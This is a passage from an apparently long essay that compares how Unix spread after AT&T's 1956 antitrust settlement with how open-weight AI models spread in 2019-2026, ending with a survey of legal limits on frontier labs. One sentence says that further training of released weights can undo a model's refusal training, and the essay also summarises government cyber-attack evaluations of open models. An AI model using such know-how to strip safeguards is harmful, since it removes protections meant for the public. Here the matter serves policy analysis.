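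Torvalds has made a narrower claim than Bezroukov. In a 1993 interview with the magazine *Meta*, he said that Linux would probably never have happened if 386BSD had been available when he started. He had said much the same about GNU's unfinished kernel in January 1992, while arguing with Tanenbaum on the Minix newsgroup. Neither remark concerns the lawsuit. He started before Berkeley had released Net2 and a year before USL sued, so the suit cannot explain why he had no free system to use.

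The suit could still explain why people went on choosing Linux after 386/BSD appeared, but there were other reasons. Jolitz had a full-time job and could not keep up with the corrections that users sent him, and within months some of them had formed NetBSD to do the work themselves. FreeBSD followed a few months later, which divided the effort again. Torvalds, meanwhile, kept taking in other people's changes and publishing new versions. Nobody seems to have counted the users or companies that avoided BSD for fear of legal trouble, so it is hard to claim more than that the suit probably helped Linux keep a lead it had already begun to build.

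### Where Unix descendants run today

Every computer on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers has run Linux since November 2017. Google's Android, which uses the Linux kernel, and Apple's iOS together run about 99 per cent of the world's smartphones, by StatCounter's measure of web traffic. Google reported three billion active Android devices in 2021, and Apple reported 2.35 billion active devices of all kinds in January 2025.

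Part of the software in Apple's phones and computers descends from code released by the Berkeley group that Joy and Fabry started. An Android phone's kernel uses the design of Unix but none of AT&T's code. Sony built the system software of its PlayStation 4 and 5 on FreeBSD, and Netflix streams its video from FreeBSD servers. Desktop computers are the main exception, since most run Windows and only a few per cent run Linux.

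## Did the settlement cause the spread of Unix?

The claim that the 1956 settlement caused the spread of Unix combines six smaller claims, some with much better evidence than others. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each one and what else could explain the same outcome.

| Claim | Evidence | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment kept AT&T from selling Unix as a product | Fair: AT&T acted as if it did, but no court ruled on software | Managers' low interest in software |
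| For that reason AT&T licensed Unix cheaply, with source code | Fair for the lack of support, weak for the low price | Bell Labs' ties with universities |
| The cheap licence led universities to adopt Unix | Strong | Cheap computers, the 1974 paper, the system's design |
| University use produced Berkeley's version | Strong | DARPA's money |
| The end of the sales bar led AT&T to tighten its terms | Weak for teaching, strong for marketing | The rising commercial value of Unix |
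| The tighter terms led others to write replacements | Strong for Minix, partial for GNU, indirect for Linux | Cheap personal computers, Stallman's principles |

Nobody disputes that universities adopted Unix or that Berkeley built on it. The settlement helped cause those events only if it explains why AT&T let universities have the source code, so the first two claims matter most.

### Whether AT&T had to hand Unix over

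Cole gives the settlement the most credit for the spread of Unix. He says AT&T had to offer all its inventions to universities free of charge, and to companies on "fair and reasonable terms", so the law required it to supply Unix to anyone who asked. The text of the judgment does not support this. It required AT&T to license patents and to give patent licensees manufacturing information, and it gave universities no better terms than anyone else.

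After hearing that some people had considered suing AT&T for refusing to release technology, Henry Spencer, who worked in the University of Toronto's zoology department, looked into whether the decree obliged the company to release Unix. In the newsgroup post *att & osf*, Spencer (1988) concluded that it did not, except probably for the patented "setuid" feature, which lets a program run with its owner's privileges. Nobody filed those lawsuits.

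Cole also says that the court in the Berkeley case declared the ideas in Unix open because the decree had required AT&T to license them. Debevoise instead based his doubts on the missing copyright notices and on how much of the code was already public. Cole's source for the claim is an article published in 1987, five years before the lawsuit.

His belief is understandable, though. AT&T's Otis Wilson explained in *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* that the company chose to license software under the procedures it had set up for the decree. This voluntary policy would have looked just like a legal duty to the people signing the forms.

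### Whether AT&T could sell it

The usual account is that the judgment forbade AT&T to sell Unix, so the company let universities have it for almost nothing. Cook (2010), in *Why AT&T licensed UNIX to universities*, quotes this version from a programming manual, *The Linux Programming Interface*. In 2020 the digital rights group EFF went further and wrote that without the decree AT&T "would never have allowed this Unix culture to flourish". (It also wrote that AT&T never marketed Unix, which overlooks System V.)

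Wilson disagreed. He wrote that the decree did not address software, so AT&T was neither obliged to license it nor "restrained from entering the software business". He was right that AT&T had no obligation to license software, but his second claim is doubtful, because the ban in Section V was broad enough to cover software without mentioning it.

AT&T had an argument, which neither side of this debate mentions, that the settlement allowed Western Electric to supply Unix to outsiders. Western Electric issued the Unix licences, and it was subject to Section IV, not Section V. Section IV let it carry on any type of business that it already carried on for the Bell companies. Once Western Electric began distributing Unix tapes in late 1980, its lawyers could have said that supplying outsiders was the same type of business. The argument was weaker during the 1970s, when Bell Labs sent out the tapes.

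The company licences are a bigger problem for the usual account. AT&T was in effect selling Unix to companies for $20,000, and the government does not seem to have objected. The judgment may explain why AT&T did not advertise or support Unix, but it did not stop AT&T from charging for it.

### How the lawyers handled the doubt

The third explanation is that the judgment was unclear and AT&T's lawyers were cautious. Wilson is the best witness for it, since he ran the licensing and wrote in January 1985, when the events were fairly recent. He says universities were asking for AT&T's software as early as 1967, and managers wondered whether the judgment required them to license it or forbade them to. To find out, they would have had to go back to the Justice Department, and few of them wanted to.

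AT&T could also have asked the court, since Section XVII of the judgment let either side apply at any time for a ruling on what a provision meant. Biunno noted in 1981 that outsiders had used this clause, but that it had never come up between the government and AT&T. AT&T went 25 years without asking, and then asked only because the FCC had ordered something that the Justice Department thought illegal. Its reluctance made sense, because the same clause let the government ask for stricter terms.

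Steve Johnson, who worked on Unix's C compiler at Bell Labs, gives a similar account of the lawyers in *Comments in early Unix systems* (Johnson, 2018). He recalled that the patent department usually waited about five years for a precedent, and that when it did act, it often reversed itself. Before one release the programmers had to put a copyright notice on every file, and six months later they had to remove them all. That may be why 32V lacked the notices that AT&T's subsidiary needed in 1993. Johnson also asked the lawyers to put part of the compiler in the public domain, so that other companies' versions of C would stay compatible. After months of meetings they refused.

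Johnson believed that the decree obliged AT&T to patent everything it could. He remembered somebody redescribing an algorithm for generating permutations as a computer built from relays, in case that made it patentable. Biunno's summary of the decree includes no such duty. Either the lawyers read more into the decree than it contained, or people at Bell Labs believed in rules that did not exist.

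The lawyers' caution best explains the evidence, since it accounts for both the fees and the refusal of support. But they may not have been stricter than the judgment required, because Section V may well have covered selling an operating system. They guessed at the meaning of an unclear text and chose the option least likely to get the company into court. The company still ended up in court in 1974.

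Historians have tended to mix these explanations. Kelty attributes the liberal licence to Bell Labs' close academic ties, which few industrial laboratories had, and to AT&T's regulated monopoly, which kept it out of the software market. He adds in a note that Salus traced the practice directly to the 1956 decree, which required AT&T to license its patents "for nominal fees". Not all the fees were nominal, and the decree's text does not support the step from patents to software.

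### Whether the price would have been low anyway

AT&T had reasons unrelated to antitrust to be generous to universities. Wilson describes a long-standing bond between Bell Labs and academics, which helped the company recruit talented researchers, and a "genuine desire to share the technology". By the early 1970s AT&T had released about two dozen software packages under licence. The first universities to ask for Unix got it free, under simple letters from Bell Labs' patent attorneys, and formal licences came only when there were too many requests to handle. AT&T also kept a large academic discount after August 1982, when it could charge whatever it liked. So it would probably have licensed Unix cheaply to universities even without the judgment.

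The judgment more likely explains the lack of support, though only recollections connect the two.

The sales bar may have mattered most because it kept AT&T from selling computers. A company that sells computers has a good reason to keep its operating system off its rivals' machines. AT&T had no such reason, and it lost nothing when Unix moved from DEC's machines to Interdata's, or when Berkeley built its own version. Kelty similarly argues that a fully commercial computer company would never have allowed Berkeley's version. If AT&T had been selling computers in 1973, it might have offered Unix only to people who bought one. This is a guess, but it is based on what IBM and DEC did as computer sellers.

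### How IBM shared its source code, and stopped

IBM makes a good comparison because it settled its own antitrust suit on 25 January 1956, one day after AT&T. Like AT&T, IBM had a duty to license patents. Trade Regulation Reporter's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) summarises this duty, which covered patents on its machines, mostly at reasonable royalties. But the settlement did not bar IBM from selling its main product, computers. It ordered IBM to sell them, because the company had normally only leased its equipment. U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *IBM 1956 Consent Decree* (1956) also required IBM to let customers experiment with their machines without its approval.

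IBM's decree did not mention programs, but one clause may have covered them as a service. If customers who leased IBM's machines got a service at no separate charge, customers who bought the machines had to get it on the same terms, except for maintenance and repairs. If the clause did cover programs, IBM could not give them only to customers who leased, but it could still charge everyone for them.

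For more than a decade IBM gave its software away. According to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*, free programs encouraged customers to buy IBM's machines, and customers contributed their own programs until IBM had a vast free library. This made it hard for other companies to sell software. Informatics charged $30,000 for a business program called Mark IV in 1967, and its president later said that potential buyers were "astounded".

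*Intangible Machines*, a chapter on the legal history of software, records that the Justice Department and Applied Data Research, a software company, both sued IBM in 1969. That year IBM began charging separately for many programs. Kelty adds that IBM also wanted to sell software that would run on all its own machines, so the lawsuits were not the only reason. Still, antitrust law pushed IBM into selling software while keeping AT&T out of the business.

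Charging for programs did not immediately close the source code. A newsgroup post from 1988, *IBM policies on distribution of "source"*, says that customers had until fairly recently been able to get most of the source of MVS, a mainframe operating system, at least on microfiche. This changed in February 1983, when IBM (1983) announced that it would ship selected new programs only as object code, the form that the machine runs. According to the programme for *Session S987* (1988) of SHARE, IBM's user group, IBM wanted to protect its trade secrets and stop customers' programmers from changing its software. Customers complained that they needed the source to make their own changes and to "compensate for the shoddy documentation".

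AT&T had announced System V, its first supported Unix, only a month before IBM's new policy. The two companies had very different legal positions before 1982, yet by the early 1980s both were trying to control their source code more tightly. That suggests the growing value of software mattered at least as much as any decree.

### DEC and the universities

DEC's customers also exchanged programs through their user group, and DEC supplied listings of its VMS operating system on microfiche. But DEC sold its software, so it had little reason to welcome Unix. Kelty points out that the user groups of this period each formed around one manufacturer's computers. Members had little reason to share programs with people who owned a different machine, because the programs would not run on it.

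Universities gave away their own software though no decree required it. Since the 1960s, Berkeley's electrical engineers had run an Industrial Liaison Office that sent source code to almost anyone who asked, mostly companies. SPICE, a program that simulates electronic circuits, spread through the electronics industry this way. According to Cole, the office already knew how to collect licences and mail tapes when Joy had his first Unix tape to distribute. Berkeley also needed AT&T's permission. In *Some Berkeley Unix history*, one veteran lists a licensee's rights, which include modifying the code and exchanging the results with other licensees.

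Sharing source code was normal in the 1960s and did not depend on a sales bar. Without the judgment, university programmers would still have swapped programs in the 1970s, but they might not have had an operating system that came with its source code, moved easily between different manufacturers' computers and belonged to a company with no computers to sell. The judgment was probably part of the reason AT&T had no computers to sell, and Thompson and Ritchie were responsible for making Unix easy to move.

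### The other causes

The low price of the computers that could run Unix helped it spread, independently of AT&T's fee. Cole says large systems in the mid-1970s usually started at $500,000, several times the price of a machine that could run Unix, and often cost millions. He doubts Unix would have succeeded if it had needed a much bigger computer. Student labor was also cheap, so a department with the code could afford to improve the system. But DEC's own operating systems ran on the same machines, so cheap hardware does not explain why people chose Unix over them.

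Cole does not claim that Unix was better by the usual standards. It lacked a proper Fortran compiler, and many people in the industry thought it was a toy. Programmers liked it because other programmers had written it for their own use and because they could change whatever they disliked. That appeal helps explain its spread, since the same cheap licence for a dull program would have achieved little. Of AT&T's two dozen packages, Wilson counted only ten with much potential.

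The paper's publication brought in many of the first users. According to *On the Early History and Impact of Unix*, John Lions had his tape by December 1974, five months after the paper appeared. Bell Labs' researchers routinely published their work, so the paper would presumably have come out even without the judgment.

DARPA's contract with Berkeley helps to explain why Berkeley's version of Unix became so important, but it cannot explain the first wave of adoption, because Unix was already common in universities when this public funding began. Kelty cites an estimate that 98 per cent of American computer science departments put the Internet protocols into their Unix systems. He thinks the timing was lucky, because a few years later competing manufacturers might have produced incompatible versions.

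The settlement was therefore one cause among several. It probably made AT&T a more careless owner of Unix, which benefited Unix users. There is no good way to estimate how much later or less widely Unix would have spread without the settlement.

### Whether AT&T closed Unix because the bar ended

AT&T restricted classroom use of the source code in 1979, before the sales bar ended in August 1982, so the end of the bar did not directly cause the restriction. The company might have been anticipating the change, since the FCC issued a tentative decision in 1979 on letting it into competitive markets. But Tanenbaum and Ritchie both attributed the restriction to trade secrecy, and neither mentioned the FCC. AT&T had learned that companies would pay for Unix, which gave it enough reason to protect the source code.

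After the bar ended, AT&T began to market and support Unix and set new commercial terms. Cole recalls that AT&T wrote a new licence for every release, and that DEC, Hewlett-Packard and IBM felt it was changing the rules after they had invested in Unix. He thinks that the harder AT&T tried to control Unix users, the more influence over them it lost.

Several people besides Stallman and Tanenbaum wrote replacements, and not all of them were reacting to the 1979 terms. Bill Plauger, who had left AT&T, produced the first imitation, Idris, which copied the behaviour of the Sixth Edition. Coherent imitated the Seventh. AT&T asked Ritchie and others to investigate Coherent, and decided it was different enough to leave alone. Idris and Coherent were commercial products, so the high price of a company licence probably mattered more to their makers than the ban on teaching. Researchers in France wrote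 a version in the programming language Pascal. Douglas Comer, another textbook author, published a teaching system, Xinu, in 1984, three years before Minix.

### Three mechanisms

An incumbent, the firm that already dominates a market when a new technology appears, keeps a product secret to protect its sales, so barring it from selling the product removes much of the reason for secrecy. This works only if the firm believes that the bar covers the product and will be enforced, and if it has no other way to profit. AT&T could still collect licence fees, so it gave universities the source code but kept it a trade secret. Someone inside the firm also has to want to share the product, because a bar on selling does not oblige anyone to release it. The effect fades once the firm sees a chance to make money from the product.

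A duty to license spreads knowledge where the incumbent cannot shut rivals out. After 1956, other companies built on Bell's patents in many fields, but hardly at all in telephones, where the Bell companies bought from Western Electric. The duty must also cover the form the knowledge takes. The judgment covered patents, but AT&T protected the Unix code as a trade secret, so the duty to license contributed little to Unix beyond an office equipped to handle the licensing paperwork.

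Closing something that many people have already learned provokes independent rewrites only if those people know how the original works, the law lets them write their own version, and the job is small enough. Copyright law allowed rewrites of Unix, and one determined professor could replace its kernel. IBM's customers were just as annoyed when it stopped supplying source code, but the members of SHARE, an IBM user group, responded by forming committees. They depended on very large programs that ran on IBM's own machines, so rewriting those programs was probably never realistic.

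## How open-weight AI models spread, 2019 to 2026

None of the companies that have released AI model weights since 2019 was barred from selling its models. Each could have offered its model only as a hosted model, which users can reach only through the servers of its developer or another provider. Several sold hosted access to the same model they gave away. The 1956 judgment may have helped Unix spread beyond Bell Labs, but open weights spread without a similar judgment, so these companies must have had other reasons for releasing them.

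### A published design and a leaked model

Nearly every large language model uses the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier models read text one word after another, which made training slow. The transformer can relate words that are far apart, and it records each word's position at the start, so many chips can work on a text at once. According to *Captured Innovation*, Showalter and Edelson's history of inventions at IBM, AT&T and Google, this let developers train on vastly more data in the same time. Companies in the field usually published their models as well as their research, and Google did so with BERT, an early transformer model, in 2018.

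When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to share any patents and to encourage its researchers to publish code. According to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), OpenAI released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. In 2019 it published a smaller version of GPT-2 first and the full one later, because it feared that stronger models could do harm, for example in influence campaigns. This was a self-imposed release limit, a rule on whether, when or to whom a developer may make a model or its weights available. From GPT-3 on, OpenAI kept the weights secret. Some observers noted that the secrecy began when the models became economically useful. AT&T had similarly tightened its terms for Unix once companies were willing to pay for it.

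Meta also restricted access at first. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, described how it had trained the model, and offered the weights to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. On 3 March somebody leaked the weights to the public. Meta tried to get the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would promote innovation and security and that Meta could still make a profit, according to *Untangling AI Openness* by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma. Releasing open models profitably was easier for Meta than for OpenAI, because Meta earned its money from advertising and had no sales of AI models to lose. AT&T had been in a similar position in the 1970s, when it had no computers to sell, but that was the result of a court decree, and Meta was under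 no such restriction. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more guarded, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

People noticed the resemblance between Llama and Unix early. In the blog post *Llama/Unix*, Rickard pointed out that both came out of a large company's research budget and went to academics first, and he wondered who would write the "Linux of Llama". The comparison is weaker after that first stage. AT&T's licensees mostly kept the Unix source code among themselves for years, but Meta's restriction on Llama failed within eight days. AT&T then tightened its terms, while Meta loosened its own.

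The many variants of Llama contained Meta's weights, much as Berkeley's version of Unix contained AT&T's code. Linux contained none of that code, so its closest equivalents are the models that other companies soon trained for themselves, including Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

### The Chinese releases and OpenAI's return

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model about four months earlier. A week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value in a sell-off that the press attributed to R1.

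Chinese companies have dominated the field since R1. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, included a timeline of key open-weight releases. Eight of the nine releases after R1 came from Chinese companies: Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Of the eight before it, Meta made four, Mistral two and DeepSeek two.

The Chinese companies' reasons for giving their weights away are less clear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which announced its current flagship in October 2026, has a heading about "advancing the frontier of open intelligence" but no real argument. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests a commercial motive for the earlier Kimi K3. Free weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help it compete with American companies that keep theirs private. Moonshot did not respond to the magazine's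 request for comment.

The explanation is plausible, because Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes Moonshot as competing with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that cannot serve every customer loses less by letting others run its model. Moonshot did keep a short head start. It sold access to K3.1 Pro from 23 October and had promised the weights by 4 November.

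OpenAI's return to open weights looks like a response to this competition. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In the same week it launched the stronger GPT-5 without releasing the weights.

### One monopolist and several rivals

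AT&T was the sole owner of Unix, so the spread of Unix depended at first on what AT&T's lawyers allowed. AT&T's control of the telephone network also let it hold back its own inventions. Bell Labs engineers invented the modem in 1958 for the SAGE air-defence system, and AT&T began selling one in 1959. AT&T banned other companies' equipment from its lines until 1968, then made customers pay for a "protective device" between the line and any other company's modem. It challenged the FCC's rules allowing direct connection in court and lost in 1977. In 1981 Hayes, a company founded after the rules changed, sold the first modem that a computer could dial by itself.

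Showalter and Edelson call this pattern "captured innovation", in which a dominant firm keeps an invention off the market or ties it to what it already sells. They see it again at Google, which trained a language model called LaMDA in 2020 and did not release it. According to news reports, managers feared that a chatbot would hurt the company's reputation. A chatbot was also hard to combine with search advertising. By 2023 every author of the transformer paper had left Google.

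But Google had no network it could shut competitors out of. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 using the design Google had published, and Google released its own chatbot about four months later without a court order. Google also fits the pattern less closely than AT&T, because it published the idea but held back the product.

The field has stayed competitive. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count four companies with a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They write that Google would have been the obvious candidate for a monopoly in 2017. Open-weight developers trail the leaders, with models that would have been the best in the world six months earlier.

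They give two reasons why followers can keep up. First, the cost of training a model to a given standard has been halving about every eight months. Second, doubling a model's performance takes many times the computing power, so a company that spends a small fraction of the leader's budget ends up not far behind.

Their argument fits the market as a whole better than its very top, where they count only three or four companies. Some of the followers' speed may also come from distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), which works only while somebody else pays for the stronger model.

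Even so, the market is very different from Bell's. Interconnects counts about four substantial providers of hosted models and describes the open-weight market as far more crowded. With that many owners, it takes only one company's release to put weights of a given quality into circulation, whatever the others prefer.

### What weights give away that source code did not, and the reverse

A programmer who read the Unix source code could see how each part worked and why, and Lions taught a course from it. Nobody can read model weights that way. The choices that produced them are in the training data and training code, which developers usually don't release. Nobel and colleagues object to calling a model simply "open" or "closed" because a developer can release or withhold each part separately. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases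 it examined came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

In that respect open weights resemble the machine-readable copies of Unix that manufacturers shipped to their customers, which people could run but not easily understand. But anyone who has the weights can change them without understanding them, by training the model further. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro this way, starting from Kimi K3. Others can use the same method to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

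Tanenbaum and Torvalds each wrote a replacement for the Unix kernel on a personal computer, but nobody can build a frontier AI model that way. OpenAI put the cost of training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, at over $100 million. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out its research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about the same price.

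As a rough check, a $100 million cost that halved every eight months would have fallen to about $16 million in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. DeepSeek therefore either beat the trend by a factor of three or more, or left out costs that OpenAI included. Either way, a company or a government could afford the price but a professor could not, and someone who downloads the weights pays none of it.

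Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the model's weights. Storing the weights at eight bits per parameter takes about 2.8 terabytes of memory, or fifteen chips with 192 gigabytes each, which is far more than a home computer has. The need for expensive hardware is not entirely new, since the machines on which universities ran Unix in the 1970s cost tens of thousands of dollars.

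People without the hardware can now also rent time on someone else's. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two hosted Anthropic models. At advertised prices it cost an estimated $46 with Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though neither got as far through the attack as the better Anthropic model.

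AT&T knew who held Unix licences, so when the tape of fifty fixes got out, its lawyers could telephone every licensee. Meta had no list of who held the leaked LLaMA weights. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, but AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public.

A developer has to remove anything it doesn't want in the model before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above Kimi K3's 33 per cent.

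### How far open models trail hosted ones

According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was the strongest from an American company. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro matched the best hosted models on some tasks. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In Europe, Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported.

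People usually express the gap as time, by counting the days since a publicly available hosted model first matched or beat the open model's score on some test. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best hosted model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

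The other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its own index. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. The online post *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

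| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro on the day of release, Artificial Analysis index | 64 days |
| Raschka | K3.1 Pro a month later, same index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, Epoch's index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
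| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows probably differ because developers can tune a model to public test questions. If so, public tests make open models look better than they are, and the true gap in everyday use may be closer to the longer figure. But the post is based on only about 110 results.

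The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag just as much. By Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, which implies that it had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May. The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out that December, seven months after GPT-4o.

The measures differ even on when the gap was smallest. The benchmark post puts this around the release of R1. By Raschka's measure, R1 launched 130 days behind, a larger gap than for Llama 3.1, Kimi K3 (95 days) or K3.1 Pro. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI abilities "jagged", because a system may do well on hard tasks and fail simpler ones. A single figure for the lag does not show this unevenness.

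#### The cyber estimate

AISI's estimate combines two kinds of test. In one, models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as hosted models from four months earlier. In the other, models tried to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

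AISI trusts the second comparison less, because the test used few simulated networks and could not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain long tasks. AISI also made little effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it may have slightly underrated them. Its estimate does not cover the hosted models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose cyber abilities jumped sharply. Open models might take longer to catch up after a jump like that.

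#### Whether the gap is closing

AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been for most of 2025. Epoch AI's index showed the gap widening, from an average of three months in October 2025 to four months in 2026. Both could be right, since AISI measured hacking ability and Epoch AI measured general ability.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task hosted models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, while for open models it doubles every 3.9 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling for hosted models, so the best of them can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but extrapolating from such trends can easily mislead.

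In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* made a similar projection from an Artificial Analysis index, though the average lag over 18 benchmarks was still just under five months. By Raschka's count, the best open model was 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag behind the laboratories' unreleased models is presumably longer, since these measures all count from the day a hosted model becomes public.

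### How bond markets reacted

Investors seem to treat open and hosted releases differently. Two economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, had found that interest rates on long-term American government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them hosted. Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, of which 23 were open and 24 hosted. He looked at a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it, and estimated this equation:

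$$\Delta y_t = \sum_{i \in \text{open}} \sum_{s=-15}^{15} \alpha_s \, 1[t = t_i + s] + \sum_{j \in \text{hosted}} \sum_{s=-15}^{15} \beta_s \, 1[t = t_j + s] + \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

Δy is the change in a bond's yield (the interest rate implied by its price) on trading day *t*, and *t* with a model's subscript is that model's release date. The term in square brackets is one when day *t* falls *s* days from a release, and zero otherwise. Each α is the average move on a given day around an open release, each β is the same for a hosted release, μ is the usual daily drift and ε is everything else. The αs or βs add up to the total move over the window.

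The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around hosted releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference of 27 to 30 points is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The evidence for the rise after open releases is weaker, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.08, and in some checks the rise was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

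The split held when he dropped individual releases, shortened or lengthened the window, or compared the result with 5,000 random draws of dates. Open models also tend to be weaker, and many are Chinese, but neither a model's score, its distance from the best model, nor its country explained the pattern.

Investors' reasons are a matter of guesswork. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead a wider range of firms to borrow and invest in their own AI, which would push interest rates up. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, both of which raise long-term rates in theory. His method assumes that developers do not time their releases to coincide with other news that moves bonds. With 47 releases in under three years, many of the windows overlap, so some of the pattern could still come from unrelated events.

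## Legal limits on frontier AI labs, 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, American and European governments had mostly told frontier labs to test their models and publish the results, or asked to see new models before release. None of their limits was a sales bar or a duty to license like those in the 1956 AT&T settlement. The nearest thing to a sales bar lasted eighteen days, and nobody had required a lab to let rivals use its models or patents.

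| Measure | What it does | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Requires documentation and, for the most powerful models, testing and incident reports | Developers offering models in the EU, with some relief for open models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Requires published safety plans and incident reports | Developers of very large models | In force |
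| New York's RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties | Large developers | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Commerce Department letter of June 2026 | Required a licence before any foreign person used two models | Anthropic | Withdrawn |
| Federal review before release | Gives the government up to 30 days' early access | American developers of the strongest closed models | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Would let the government block dangerous models | Frontier developers | Proposed |
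| Chinese draft export controls | Could restrict the release of weights | Chinese developers | Proposed |
| US advisory on distillation | Accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models | Nobody | Advice only |
| Sherman Act | Forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade | All competitors | In force |

### Duties to evaluate and disclose

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Article 53 requires every developer to write technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases the weights under a free licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, is exempt from the first two requirements.

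That relief ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest open-weight models probably exceed that threshold. Article 55 then requires their developers, like developers of hosted models, to test the models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a study of American antitrust law, Felstead (2025) credits such provisions with raising the minimum safety standard for all developers at once.

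California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report on how they assessed it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under the law, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so developers who publish weights have the same duties. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

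A developer that complies with these laws can release whatever it likes, since none of them requires permission. But their future is uncertain. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Commerce and Anthropic's models

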